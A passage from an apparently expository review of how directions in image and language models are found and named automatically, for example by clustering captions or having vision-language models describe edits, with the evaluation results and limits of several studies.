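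A search that starts from prompts, like one that uses labels, finds only what someone thought of beforehand. Skierś and colleagues make the same objection to methods that compare pairs of contrasting prompts. Probably nobody would have written a prompt for the white-background direction that Voynov and Babenko found in BigGAN. Prompts also don't rank directions, whereas PCA and the Jacobian indicate which ones produce large changes. A prompt's vector also contains everything the model associates with the words, including age, clothing and style.

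*SCALEX* partly gets around this limit by clustering. The researchers recorded vectors for 24,700 food captions and grouped them with an algorithm. They expected the groups to follow ingredients, and many did, with separate clusters for sandwiches, pies and salads. But the dishes in one cluster had only a square plate in common, and another cluster contained rectangular plates. A language model can name such a cluster by reading its captions, which is easier than describing a vector. The captions still have to mention the plate, though, so clustering can't reveal a change that no caption describes.

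### Names from a vision-language model

Another option is to keep the unsupervised search and name the directions with a model that accepts images and writes text. To name its sliders, *SliderSpace* showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet several pairs of images, before and after each edit, and asked it what had changed. Finding 64 directions took less than two hours on one data-centre graphics card. People preferred the resulting collections of images to those of the unedited model in 66 to 72 per cent of comparisons, depending on whether they judged diversity, usefulness or creativity. They did not judge the labels, so the accuracy of the names is unknown.

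The names can also describe only the directions that the search found, and this search depends on CLIP. The researchers acknowledge that CLIP's features may miss some culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. When they replaced CLIP with a face recognition network, they found finer changes to faces.

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic descriptions with human-written ones. Its method shows a model two rows of images, made by applying the same latent change to different starting points, and tells the model that both rows share a pattern. The method asks for a description several times and compares the answers. If their average similarity is below 0.26, it returns "No clear explanation". Otherwise it returns the answer most like the others.

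The second row automates what a careful person does by looking at several samples. For a diffusion model of faces, GPT-4o's plain descriptions scored 0.1 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with three annotators' descriptions. The full method scored 18.5, but only 0.2 without the instruction to compare the rows. These scores are hard to interpret, since two correct descriptions can share few words. The researchers also chose the cutoff of 0.26 to match the annotators' judgments on the same datasets, so it might work less well on new ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its poor score is weak evidence about current models.

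Later studies asked people to rate the labels directly. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) named axes in language models. They sampled 30 answers to one prompt, averaged each answer's activations and kept the first two principal components. They then steered the model both ways along each component. A second language model read the two resulting texts, named the difference and decided which end had more of the named trait.

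Before seeing any of this, eight people had listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 per cent of the automatic names matched a control they had listed, compared with 38.4 per cent when the researchers ran PCA on text embeddings instead of activations. A match required only that the two phrases have similar embeddings, so "snarkiness" could count as "sarcasm". In a separate test, raters judged the label mostly or highly accurate for the two texts 75.6 per cent of the time. This test compared the ratings with the midpoint of the scale and included no deliberately wrong labels, so we can't tell how generous the raters were.

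*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared machine-written and human-written names for concepts inside a language model. Nine people wrote names after seeing only the words associated with each concept. Raters then scored these names, a machine-written name and two plausible wrong ones, without knowing which was which. They gave the machine-written name at least 4 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for the human-written names, and scored the wrong names far lower. This is the strongest evidence that automatic names can be as good as human ones, although the names described lists of words, which are easier to summarise than changes in a picture.

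*Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (Tang, Lagzian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test for images. A multimodal model described 5,309 visual features, and four people judged whether the descriptions fitted images that activated the features. They judged that the descriptions fitted in 93.2 per cent of 11,160 cases. But Tang and colleagues had already discarded every feature whose description scored 80 per cent or less, and some of the remaining descriptions are very broad, such as "Depiction of human figures and interactions in various settings". Such a description is rarely wrong but is of little use to an editor. On chest X-rays, where a description has to be specific to be useful, agreement with two radiologists was 74 per cent.

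A model can name an edit only if it detects the change, and some kinds of change are harder to detect than others. *DifFRACT* (2026) used the vision-language model Qwen3.6-35B to label the effects of edits on FLUX images. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, it agreed with each person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In other experiments, with only one annotator, agreement was 81 per cent or higher on questions about colour and negation, 72 per cent on counting and 63 per cent on reflections. In one set of 85 images, the annotator judged that the edit had removed the reflection in 44, while the model labelled it as removed in only 16. A model that misses such changes might label a direction as having no effect when it does have one.

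Requiring names to be unique can make them misleading. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* named 40 image sliders by comparing edited images with 867 candidate labels. For each slider, it used five starting images and gave more weight to those that changed more. It also subtracted each image's average similarity to all the labels so that generic words would not always score highest. A language model then revised the names and made sure that no two sliders in the same group shared one. But two sliders can do nearly the same thing, as Park and colleagues' five "Zebra" directions did, and giving them different names would hide this from the user.

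The names also depend on which model assigns them, especially for impressions such as "elegant". Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, had six vision-language models rank 3D objects between pairs of opposite adjectives. On the three pairs that applied to every kind of object, average agreement between the models ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. If one model labels a slider "more elegant", another may therefore label it differently. Bux and colleagues add that people may disagree with the models even where the models agree with each other.
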